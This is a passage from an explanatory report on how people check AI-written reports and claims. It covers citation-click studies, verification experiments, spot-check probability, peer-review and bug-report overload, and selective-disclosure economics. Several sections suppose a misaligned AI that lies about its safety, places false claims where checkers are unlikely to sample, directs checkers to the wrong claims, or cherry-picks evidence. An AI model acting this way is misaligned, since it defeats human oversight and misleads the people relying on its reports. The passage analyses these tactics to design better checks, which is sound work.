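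Readers seldom opened citations even before AI summaries existed. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views. Clicks were more common on short and low-quality articles, which suggests that many readers clicked to find information the article lacked rather than to check what it said.

People look at sources more often when asked to assess an answer, but still not very often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's sources got the most attention, but even then the students hovered over a source about 22 percent of the time and clicked on one about 12 percent. Twelve students are too few to compare the chatbots. Better display may not be enough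 to get people to check. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) tested four ways of showing sources, and with each, people opened the full text less than once per round on average.

People vary widely in how much they check a chatbot's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button for searching the web. The chatbot was wrong half the time, and a browser extension recorded which pages people opened. For every one of the six questions, the same 82 people visited at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 never visited one. This is far more checking than Pew found, perhaps because the participants knew researchers were recording their browsing and the search button was right in front of them.

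People who trusted chatbots in general checked less. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to how much people checked. They also rarely opened the chatbot's own links, which made up 1 percent of the non-AI pages they visited.

Visiting ordinary websites did not make people measurably more accurate. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily turn up a page with the same error. People who consulted another AI tool did better overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right, so the second AI seems to have helped people accept correct answers more than catch wrong ones.

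Low rates of checking do less harm with a published report than with a private chat, because one reader who finds a false claim in the report can tell the others. A chatbot's answer in a private chat usually has only one reader, so nobody else will check it if that person doesn't.

### Trusting citations without opening them

Citations can make an answer more convincing even to people who never look at them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Those who got citations saw either links to web pages that Google had found relevant to the answer or links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

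Answers without citations had an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points below those with relevant ones, but about 0.13 points above those with none.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust, but they did not report a separate test of that small increase. They also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The experiment is better evidence that citations raise trust in general, and that irrelevant citations do not make people trust an answer less than one with no citations.

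Few people could have noticed that a citation was irrelevant, because participants hovered over a citation to see its web address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8 percent). Those who hovered tended to trust the answer less. They may have lost trust because of what they saw, or they may have looked because they already had doubts. People who hovered over a random citation did not rate the chatbot's next answers any lower.

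The answers came from the same model in every group, so people were not necessarily wrong to trust the ones with citations. But an AI system could also gain trust by citing a real page on the right subject that does not support its claim. Such a citation would probably be more convincing than a random one, because its web address would look relevant.

### What happens when checking gets easier

One theory is that people rely on AI when checking takes more effort than they think it is worth. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by having 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation made its answer to a hard maze easier to check, and when a correct answer earned them more money.

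Most documents are harder to check by eye than mazes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested 162 people on news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from the articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

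The full article took longest to use, but the AI explanation hid the most errors. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the groups' average accuracy and how often they accepted answers:

| What people saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

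Overall accuracy was 86, 83 and 81 percent, and these differences could be due to chance. A designer who looked only at accuracy and speed might therefore choose the AI explanations, even though people who used them missed most of the errors. They did well overall because they accepted nearly every answer, and most were correct.

The participants had read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. An AI that honestly looked for errors would probably have done less harm. The result is still relevant to anchoring because a misaligned AI might also defend a false claim while appearing to check it.

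A search program picked the three paragraphs by matching words, so no AI decided which evidence people saw. But short excerpts can leave out something important. When answers summarised or listed several points, people were less accurate with either shorter format than with the full article, though the difference was statistically clear only for AI explanations.

At these speeds, checking the panel's 40 claims would take about 31 minutes with full articles and 22 minutes with excerpts. A company's policies and test logs would probably take longer to check than short news articles. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people had barely looked at the evidence, so the experiment measures how well people check once they look, but doesn't tell us how many would look.

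Two other studies suggest that people do better when they see evidence without the AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI assistant to check facts in cases where the AI was unsure. Seeing the evidence it had found, along with search results, helped people when its verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Other kinds of help were more useful when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong.

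*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could have been chance. People who worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this imbalance, but on the questions the AI got right, they scored about 8 points lower than people with no help. Hiding the AI's answer keeps the checker independent but withholds an answer that may be correct.

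### When the expert is wrong

A checker can read all the evidence and still reject a correct answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but the researchers at first marked several of those answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every such case.

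The experts rechecked their solutions because Astra's answers differed from theirs. If Astra and an expert had reached the same wrong answer, it would have passed. This could have happened, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

An audit of six physics benchmarks (sets of test questions for AI models) found the same problem on a larger scale. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 308 apparent errors by AI models. Only 19 were the models' fault, while 194 came from flawed questions or reference answers and 95 came from graders that rejected correct answers. In one case, the grading program gave a model no credit for giving the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's √6P/18.

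Not all of the 194 answers were correct, because some questions were too ambiguous to have one right answer. The audit looked only at apparent errors, so it could not show how often graders had accepted wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues warn that developers who train models on such grades may penalise correct reasoning. A model could then learn to repeat the experts' mistakes.

When an AI system is more accurate than the person checking it, the checker is wrong in most of their disagreements. Suppose an AI gets 2 percent of questions wrong, an expert gets 10 percent wrong, and their errors are independent. If they never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on about 118 of 1,000 questions, and the AI will be right on 98 of those. An expert who rejected every answer that differed from their own would catch all 20 of the AI's errors but also reject 98 correct answers.

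Deferring to the AI would still be risky for the expert, since a misaligned AI could be right about physics and lie about its own safety. The expert does better to find the step where the two solutions diverge and recalculate it. The physicists could do this because they understood the problems and had their own solutions to compare.

A legislator who cannot follow the calculation cannot settle it that way. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer. This helped when the chatbot was wrong but hurt when it was right, and it slightly lowered accuracy overall. People with more general trust in chatbots were more likely to accept wrong answers, but their trust made no clear difference to accuracy overall.

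Anchoring leaves a correct finding unsupported if people cannot follow it. This could do harm if the finding is a warning that a widely used model is dangerous. People who know less than the AI need evidence they can test without its skill. A machine-checked proof is one example, because mathematicians could rely on Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they understood it. For findings without such evidence, the panel could publish the disagreement and ask other experts to examine it before labelling the AI's answer wrong.

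### Helping people check

Showing the relevant passage next to each claim has the best support of the remedies tested here. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, it saved time without a clear loss of accuracy. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed people a design in which clicking a citation opens a panel of excerpts from the cited page. Since so few people click, it would probably be better to show the passage without requiring a click, though Irons and colleagues did not test this. Both the AI and an ordinary program should select passages, because an AI could choose a misleading excerpt. Claims that summarise several points should also link to the full document.

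Passages help only with claims that somebody checks, so readers also need to know which claims nobody has checked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people believed the unmarked false headlines more than they would have with no warnings at all. They seem to have assumed that unmarked headlines had passed a check. The effect disappeared when some true headlines were also marked as verified. The study was about news headlines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI reports, but it suggests that the panel should mark supported, unsupported and unchecked claims separately.

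Unchecked claims must not be presented as if they were false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a strict program to certify numbers in AI-written papers. In one sample, people could trace 57 percent of the numbers the program had failed to certify, and in another they could trace 72 percent.

The panel could also require each checker to record a judgement. *VArify* (2026) lists this among several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt people before they accept an AI's answer. Others delay the answer or ask people to consider alternatives. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), such methods have reduced overreliance without making people better at telling when to rely on AI. People who become more cautious about everything will accept fewer wrong answers, but they may also reject more correct ones. Checkers may also dislike the extra work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in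 *To Trust or to Think*, found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

A persuasive argument can still mislead checkers who have to record a judgement. Everyone in the experiment by Irons and colleagues had to mark each answer correct or incorrect and say how sure they were, but those who saw AI explanations still missed about 60 percent of the wrong answers. The panel should ask checkers to read the passage and record whether it supports the claim before they see any AI's opinion. If they later change their minds, the panel can keep both judgements and the reason for the change. It can also slip in a few claims it knows are false and measure how many each checker catches.

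## How much a limited number of human checks can cover

Suppose the panel finds a checker who never makes a mistake but has time to check only five of the report's 40 claims, and all five hold up. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculated in *More Claims, Less Evidence* that this should not increase readers' trust in the report very much.

### What a passed spot check is worth

The model has two kinds of report: reliable ones, in which evidence supports every claim, and unreliable ones, in which a few claims are false or unsupported. The checker picks claims at random and passes the report if none of them is found to be false.

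Suppose the unreliable version of the panel's report has two false claims. It passes if both are among the 35 claims that nobody checks. The probability is 35/40 for one false claim and then 34/39 for the other, which multiply to about 76 percent. In general, a report with *n* claims, of which *f* are false, passes a check of *b* claims with probability

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. There are 658,008 ways to choose five of the panel's 40 claims, and 501,942 of them avoid both false ones.

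Readers also want to know how likely a report is to be reliable once it has passed, which Bańka and Chudziak call the predictive value of a pass. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 reports with 40 claims each, half are reliable and half contain two false claims. If five claims in each report are checked, all 1,000 reliable reports pass, but so do about 763 of the others. Of the 1,763 reports that pass, 1,000 are reliable, so a pass raises the probability that a report is reliable from 50 to 57 percent. Bayes' rule gives this probability as *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*), where *p* is the reader's initial probability that the report is reliable and *q* is the probability that an unreliable report passes.

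More checks help, but slowly:

| Claims checked, out of 40 | Chance that a bad report passes | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 57% |
| 10 | 56% | 64% |
| 20 | 24% | 80% |
| 27 | 10% | 91% |
| 39 | 0% | 100% |

Reaching 80 percent takes 20 checks, which cover half the report. Whether 80 percent is enough depends on the stakes. If relying on a bad report does four times as much harm as relying on a good one does good, the expected harm equals the expected good at 80 percent.

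### How true claims hide false ones

Now suppose the AI system that helped the panel adds 40 more claims, all true but unimportant. A check of five claims out of the new total of 80 misses both false ones 88 percent of the time, and the chance that a report that passes is sound falls from 57 to 53 percent. In a report of only ten claims, the same check would miss both just 22 percent of the time, and the chance that a report that passes is sound would be 82 percent. Adding true claims to a report therefore makes it more likely to pass, but makes a pass weaker evidence that the report is sound.

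To keep the value of a pass at 80 percent, the checker has to examine 5 claims out of 10, 20 out of 40, or 40 out of 80. An AI system can add 40 true claims in seconds, so it can make a report too long for any fixed number of human checks. The panel could limit the report's length or require more checks for longer reports.

The panel's readers learn less from a fixed number of checks when a report is longer, because they want to know whether *any* claim is false. An opinion poll estimates a share of the population instead, so a sample of 1,000 people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. When Bańka and Chudziak kept the share of false claims at one in five, the value of a pass fell only from 82 percent at 10 claims to 76 percent at 80. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing sloppy reports but much worse at exposing a careful report with two lies in it, which is what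 a misaligned system would probably write.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of factual claims with labels for whether the evidence supports them. For each setting, they assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable artificial reports and ran 20 random checks on each. The results matched the formula closely, which is unsurprising because the labels acted as a perfect checker and the reports were random bundles of claims. The tests confirm the arithmetic but show little about how errors occur in reports written by AI systems. As Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge, in practice claims differ in importance, checkers make mistakes, and errors may be related. If the panel's AI system misread one document and used it for six claims, a checker who found one bad claim could trace the error to the other five.

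### Choosing which claims to check

The panel can do better by checking the claims its conclusion depends on instead of picking claims at random. Suppose the conclusion depends on eight of the 40 claims. If both false claims are among those eight and the checker spends all five checks there, the checker will miss both only 11 percent of the time (3/8 × 2/7). Passing all five checks would then justify 90 percent confidence instead of 57 percent. Three more checks would cover all eight claims.

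The panel has to work out for itself which claims the conclusion depends on, because a dishonest AI system could point to the wrong ones. Debate and similar methods use AI systems to locate errors for people, but a checker who looked only where an AI pointed would depend on that AI's honesty. If the conclusion needs all 40 claims to be true, the panel can't skip any of them as background.

If a system can predict which claims people will check, it can put its false claims elsewhere. The bad report then passes every time, so passing is no evidence that a report is accurate. Checkers are fairly predictable if they favour the first page or the claims with the most convenient links. The panel should therefore freeze the text first, for example by publishing its hash, and only then draw the sample by a method the system cannot influence, such as a public lottery. The panel can also check all eight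 important claims and draw a random sample from the other 32. The system could still make false claims among those 32, but it would gain little from them.

Checkers can accept false claims and reject true ones, and both mistakes matter. If the panel's checker caught 74 percent of false claims and rejected 9 percent of true ones, as people who read full articles did in the study by Irons and colleagues, a pass on five claims would be worth only slightly less, 55 percent instead of 57. But a completely reliable report would pass only 62 percent of the time, or 15 percent if the checker examined 20 claims. The panel should therefore have a rejected claim checked again before discarding the report.

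Penalties can make a small number of checks more effective, as they do for ticket inspections on trains. If a report contains two false claims, five random checks have a 24 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Someone who stands to gain from such a report is then better off being honest if the penalty for getting caught is more than about 3.2 times the gain.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a penalty of this kind in May 2026. Authors get a one-year ban if their paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check what an AI wrote, such as an invented reference or a leftover remark from the chatbot. 404 Media quotes the explanation that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper." Treating one careless error as a sign of others is reasonable, although the spot-check model does not include that inference.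 Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

The ban falls on the human author, who has a career to protect, so authors have a reason to check an AI's work before they publish it. The ban would deter a misaligned system only if the system's goals depended on what happened to the author or on people continuing to use it.

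### One check for a million readers

If a million readers each spent 31 minutes checking all 40 claims, the checking would take more than 500,000 hours, or about 260 years of full-time work. One careful person who published the results could save them nearly all of that time. Ma (2026) makes a similar point about scientific papers in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*. A paper's author works out the structure of the argument once, but everyone who wants to check the paper has to reconstruct it.

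But each reader gains by leaving the check to somebody else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every reader values a check at ten times the effort it takes, and none of them knows what the others will do. With two readers, each checks with 90 percent probability in equilibrium, so the chance that neither does is 1 percent. With a million readers, each has good reason to expect that someone else will check, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 10 percent. A bigger audience therefore makes it less likely that anyone checks. Most readers of a public report probably wouldn't think a check was worth even half an hour of their time, in which case nobody would do it.

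The panel could resolve this dilemma by paying a few named people to do the checking. A few checkers can be enough for a very large audience if they meet some conditions.

People who check claims together should divide the work. If eight people each pick five of 40 claims at random, they will miss about 14, but if they split the list, they will check all 40.

Their mistakes also need to be independent. Three people who each catch 74 percent of false claims would together catch about 98 percent if their mistakes were unrelated, but still only 74 percent if they all missed the same claims. The panel should therefore not choose checkers who all depend on the company whose model they are checking, since they might all stay silent about the same problem.

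Finally, other people must be able to confirm an objection quickly, as they can when a checker reports that a cited document does not exist. If a checker objects that the panel's definition of honesty is too loose, readers have to decide whom to believe, so the number and skill of the checkers who agree matter more.

### Scientific papers and their reviewers

People qualified to check a report usually have many others waiting. Science already relies on a few reviewers to check each paper for everyone else, and AI has greatly increased the number of papers they have to handle.

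In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, compared with 20,569 two years earlier and 9,869 in September 2016. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that these submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the members of a large team can take turns submitting.

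Submissions in October reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. That may be an early sign that the limit is working, but one month is too short to tell.

Journals face the same pressure, and their reviewers have to read papers much more closely than arXiv's moderators do. In *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), editors of the management journal *Organization Science* studied 6,957 submissions. Submissions had risen 42 percent since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and papers that a detector flagged as heavily AI-written accounted for nearly all of the rise. The editors rejected almost all of the papers in which AI had done most of the writing, many of them at the first screening,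 but they described themselves as tired and the system as unsustainable.

The detector can recognise AI-written prose, but it cannot show whether the research behind it is sound. Reviewers had also started to use AI. The AI-written reviews covered theory more and data less than the human ones, so they were probably less useful for catching unsupported results.

Some organisers have recruited enough reviewers. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, but its review committee tripled to 28,000 members. Graduate students and junior researchers do much of this reviewing, unpaid. The number of reviewers may overstate how much checking humans do, since Ma cites a finding that AI generated 21 percent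 of the reviews at one major AI conference.

Other venues have run out of reviewers. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) described on 1 December how a paper was rejected without review because the journal had received more submissions than it could handle. Turner, a computational biologist, had reviewed 13 papers for a single journal in six months and was declining more review requests than ever.

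A large increase in papers also changes what a successful check means. *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* (Saunders, 2026) describes a toy model by the mathematician Terence Tao. Before AI, mathematicians solve 100 problems and write up 90 of the solutions carefully. With AI, they solve 5,000 and write up 500 carefully. The amount of careful work grows more than fivefold, but its share of the total falls from 90 to 10 percent.

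Tao's model is about the quality of writing, but suppose reliability fell in the same way. If a 40-claim paper passed a check of five claims, a reader who was 90 percent sure of it beforehand would become 92 percent sure, while one who was 10 percent sure would reach only 13 percent. Reviewers would have to check each paper more thoroughly than before, and they would have less time to do it.

Saunders expects readers who don't have time to check the work to judge it by the author's name instead. This saves time, and a good record is some evidence of care. But it makes it harder for newcomers to get their work considered, and protects established authors who have become careless.

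### Bug reports with and without a test case

Software developers also receive more AI-assisted reports of flaws than they can easily handle, but these reports often include a reproducer, or test case, which is an input or short program that a reviewer can run to trigger the flaw. Without one, the developers have to study the code to find out whether the flaw exists.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes an early AI-written report that was entirely false. The report cited a function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen, and it included made-up output from a debugging tool. The project had to investigate such reports before it could dismiss them. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) recounts that the project stopped paying for reports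 of security flaws on 1 February 2026 because of the volume of junk.

The junk reports then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. By October, Stenberg (2026) could write in *ignore the slop* that false reports had been practically gone since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all made with some help from AI and most of them accurate. Many came with good reproducers, which used to be difficult for reporters to make and now took "just a prompt or two."

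In May, reports were already arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer, perhaps because nobody can dismiss them quickly. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but developers still have to judge whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reviewed 45 findings from an AI scan. Five were security vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was backwards, because its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

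The browser maker Mozilla had a better experience with reports that came with test cases. Its engineers had found that it was easy to get an AI to report a plausible problem but slow to respond to one (quoted in Willison, 2026). A team at Anthropic then used Claude to look for flaws in Firefox and sent each one with a minimal test case, which let Mozilla's engineers verify the flaws quickly, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. The team scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports, and Anthropic credits Mozilla with helping it learn which test cases were worth sending.

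Mozilla later used a system in which the AI writes and runs the test case itself. If the suspected bug does not reproduce, the system can discard it before it reaches a person, PPC Land reports.

Without such a filter, reviewing a scan's findings can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours, which the company estimated would cost $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

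The test cases probably explain only part of this difference. Anthropic's team checked its own findings before submitting them and had an unusually close relationship with Mozilla, while Contrast's half hour per finding is an assumption. Test cases meant to reproduce a bug can also be wrong. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in bug reporting, found that software maintainers rejected 23.5 percent of the AI-generated ones, compared with 5.1 percent of others. Running a test case is still much faster than searching the code for a flaw that may not exist, but someone has to confirm that it tests what the report describes.

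The people who assess vulnerability reports fell behind across the industry in 2026. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, estimates that AI increased both good and bad submissions about tenfold, and observes that the queues are failing because they were designed never to miss a real flaw. Recruiting volunteers does not help much. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that outsiders cannot usefully sort real flaws from false ones unless the maintainers already trust them, because otherwise the maintainers have to check the outsiders' judgement too.

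The curl team kept fixing flaws and scheduled a release for 14 October, a few weeks early, with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). But to keep up, Stenberg was working longer hours than ever before, which worried his wife.

When checkers are overloaded, true reports wait along with false ones. Security researchers at Bynario complained that Apple's new submission rules had delayed their reports of dozens of vulnerabilities. One was a real attack on macOS worth about $200,000, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). A correct warning to the public about a dangerous AI model could likewise sit unread behind thousands of weaker ones.

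### Making authors supply the evidence

If checking is the bottleneck, the people who make claims could do more to make them easy to check. Ma argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to keep out many unserious ones, and that AI has removed this filter without making papers much easier to check. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a map of the argument that lists its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows which of them support which.

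A reviewer could then take one claim, look at the evidence linked to it, and attach an objection at that point. Several people could work on different parts at once, so a small group could cover everything more easily. A simple program could flag any claim that the author marked as supported but didn't link to evidence. The panel could do the same for its 40 claims, and the map would also show which eight the conclusion depends on.

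Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether it saves reviewers time. Ma also raises several objections to the idea. Someone can fake a blueprint as easily as a paper. An author can hide the weakest step of an argument inside one large, vague entry. Journals might demand more from authors without reducing reviewers' work, and fields that rely on interpretation may not fit the format.

Such rules also seem unlikely to restore the old filter, because an AI system that can write a paper can write its blueprint too. Experience with bug reports suggests that they don't need to. A reproducer now takes the reporter almost no effort to produce, but it is still valuable because it saves the maintainer time. A rule that shifts work onto authors should therefore be judged mainly by how much work it saves the checker. A cap on submissions slows down careful and careless authors alike, and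 makes none of their papers easier to check.

In the spot-check model, evidence that lets a program confirm claims helps much more than evidence that only speeds up reading. Suppose the panel supplied code and data with which a program could fully confirm 30 of its 40 claims. If the report contained two false claims, both would have to be among the other ten. If five random checks of those ten found no errors, the probability that the report had no false claims would be 82 percent, compared with 57 percent when the five checks are drawn from all 40. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, a person could check seven claims against short excerpts in the time it takes to check five against full articles. That would raise the probability from 57 to about 60 percent if the person made no mistakes.

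Rules about evidence also need enforcement. The journal *Science* requires authors to share their data and code, but a check of 2,680 papers from 2021 to 2024 found shared data for 69 percent of them, according to a summary by Phelan for the journal's publisher. Software can do part of this work. In *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, the journal's editor, Thorp, writes that such tools improve papers, but that the journal has to pay for licences and for people to analyse the results and deal with the problems they reveal.

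A strict rule would also reject true claims that have no simple test, such as a warning about a model when the evidence is a pattern in a few dozen conversations. The panel could send claims with runnable evidence to a fast queue and reserve a fixed share of its checkers' hours for other claims. It could choose among those partly by how much harm would follow if a claim were true and nobody read it.

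## How true evidence can support a false conclusion

Suppose the panel's checkers check all 40 claims in the report and find them true. The conclusion can still be wrong if the AI system that helped the panel found 60 results against that conclusion and mentioned none of them. The report's evidence would then be selective, meaning that it is true but leaves out results that would change the conclusion.

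### Four heads out of ten

A coin is either fair or biased to land heads 70 percent of the time. An advocate who wants people to think the coin is biased tosses it ten times and gets four heads and six tails. The advocate then shows people a video of the four heads.

A head is 1.4 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one (0.7/0.5), and a tail is 0.6 times as likely (0.3/0.5). The four heads alone therefore favour the biased coin by 1.4⁴, or about 3.8 to 1. For all ten tosses the ratio is 1.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 0.18, which favours the fair coin by about 5.6 to 1. Someone who began with no opinion would be 79 percent sure of the biased coin after watching the video, but 15 percent sure after seeing every toss.

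The video is genuine, so viewers who check it will find nothing wrong. They go wrong by asking how likely the coin was to land heads four times in a row instead of how likely the advocate was to have four heads to show. In ten tosses, a fair coin gives at least four heads 83 percent of the time and the biased coin 99 percent. If the advocate had room for only four of those tosses and picked the best, the video favours the biased coin by just 1.2 to 1. With 50 tosses to pick from, either coin would almost certainly land heads at least four times, and the video would be worthless as evidence. An AI system can select evidence in the same way, because it can read thousands of documents for every one it cites.

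### When silence counts against the speaker

Readers can protect themselves by assuming the worst. If they know that the advocate tossed the coin ten times and could have shown every toss, they should assume that the six missing tosses were tails. They then favour the fair coin by 5.6 to 1, as if they had seen all ten tosses, so the advocate gains nothing by hiding the tails.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this kind of suspicion can force full disclosure. Suppose every used car has an inspection score from 1 to 10, and sellers can hide their score but not fake it. Sellers with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a hidden score is 9 at most, and probably lower, so sellers with a 9 will show theirs too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing theirs.

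In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a version of this for a salesman with several facts about a product. As Milgrom points out, the proof needs the strong assumption that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." When an AI system makes that statement about its own search, people can seldom check that it left nothing out.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only *k* facts. The salesman shows the *k* most favorable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no more favorable. Readers of a long AI report are in much the same position.

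### When readers don't know how much there was

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when publishing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad forecast can stay silent and appear to have none.

The coin example shows how much this uncertainty is worth to the advocate. Suppose viewers think it equally likely that the advocate tossed the coin four times or ten, and they know that the advocate shows every head and hides every tail. The chance that they see exactly four heads is then as follows:

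| | Fair coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Four tosses | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| Ten tosses | 20.5% | 3.7% |
| Average | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The averages are almost equal, so viewers learn almost nothing from the four heads. This helps an advocate who is hiding six tails and would otherwise face odds of 5.6 to 1. It is unfair to an honest advocate who tossed the coin only four times and got four heads, because that advocate can't prove there were no other tosses.

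Being free to hide results also changes which projects people choose. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, describe someone choosing between a project that always returns 4 and one that returns 0 or 6 with equal probability. Observers cannot see the choice, and they do not know whether early results exist. If they expect the safe project, that person has a reason to gamble, because a 6 can be shown and a 0 hidden. Observers who understand this will expect the gamble and value it at its average of 3, so everyone ends up with the worse project. An AI research system that could hide its failures would have a similar reason to choose showy experiments over informative ones.

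People become more sceptical when they know a speaker had a lot of evidence to choose from, but not sceptical enough. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which senders could show receivers at most one piece of evidence in some versions and at most three in others. Some senders had only that many pieces, while others picked from 10 or 50. Senders mostly showed their most favourable evidence. Receivers trusted it less when the sender had more to pick from, but their guesses were still too optimistic.

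Receivers' mistakes were about as large when senders left a space empty as when they filled it with hand-picked evidence. Hand-picking did more damage overall because senders did it far more often. A minority of senders refused to show favourable evidence that they knew would mislead, but a misaligned AI system might not refuse.

Everyone in this experiment knew how much evidence the sender had, but readers of an AI report usually don't know how much the AI had. Readers may also not think about what is missing. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, senders who could reveal two attributes instead of one expected receivers to be more suspicious about anything left out, but receivers were not.

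Selected evidence misleads readers less when they know exactly how it was selected. If a lawyer searched 10,000 files for evidence against a company and the strongest evidence found was a mildly rude email, the company is probably innocent. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) proved in *Strategic Sample Selection* that for some kinds of random error, including error that follows a bell curve, selection can even make a sample more informative if the reader expects it.

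### Choosing the investigation

Advocates who are legally required to report everything they find can still influence a verdict by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report the full result honestly.

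Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a test that always implicates guilty defendants and also implicates three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, this works out as follows:

| | Test implicates | Test clears |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

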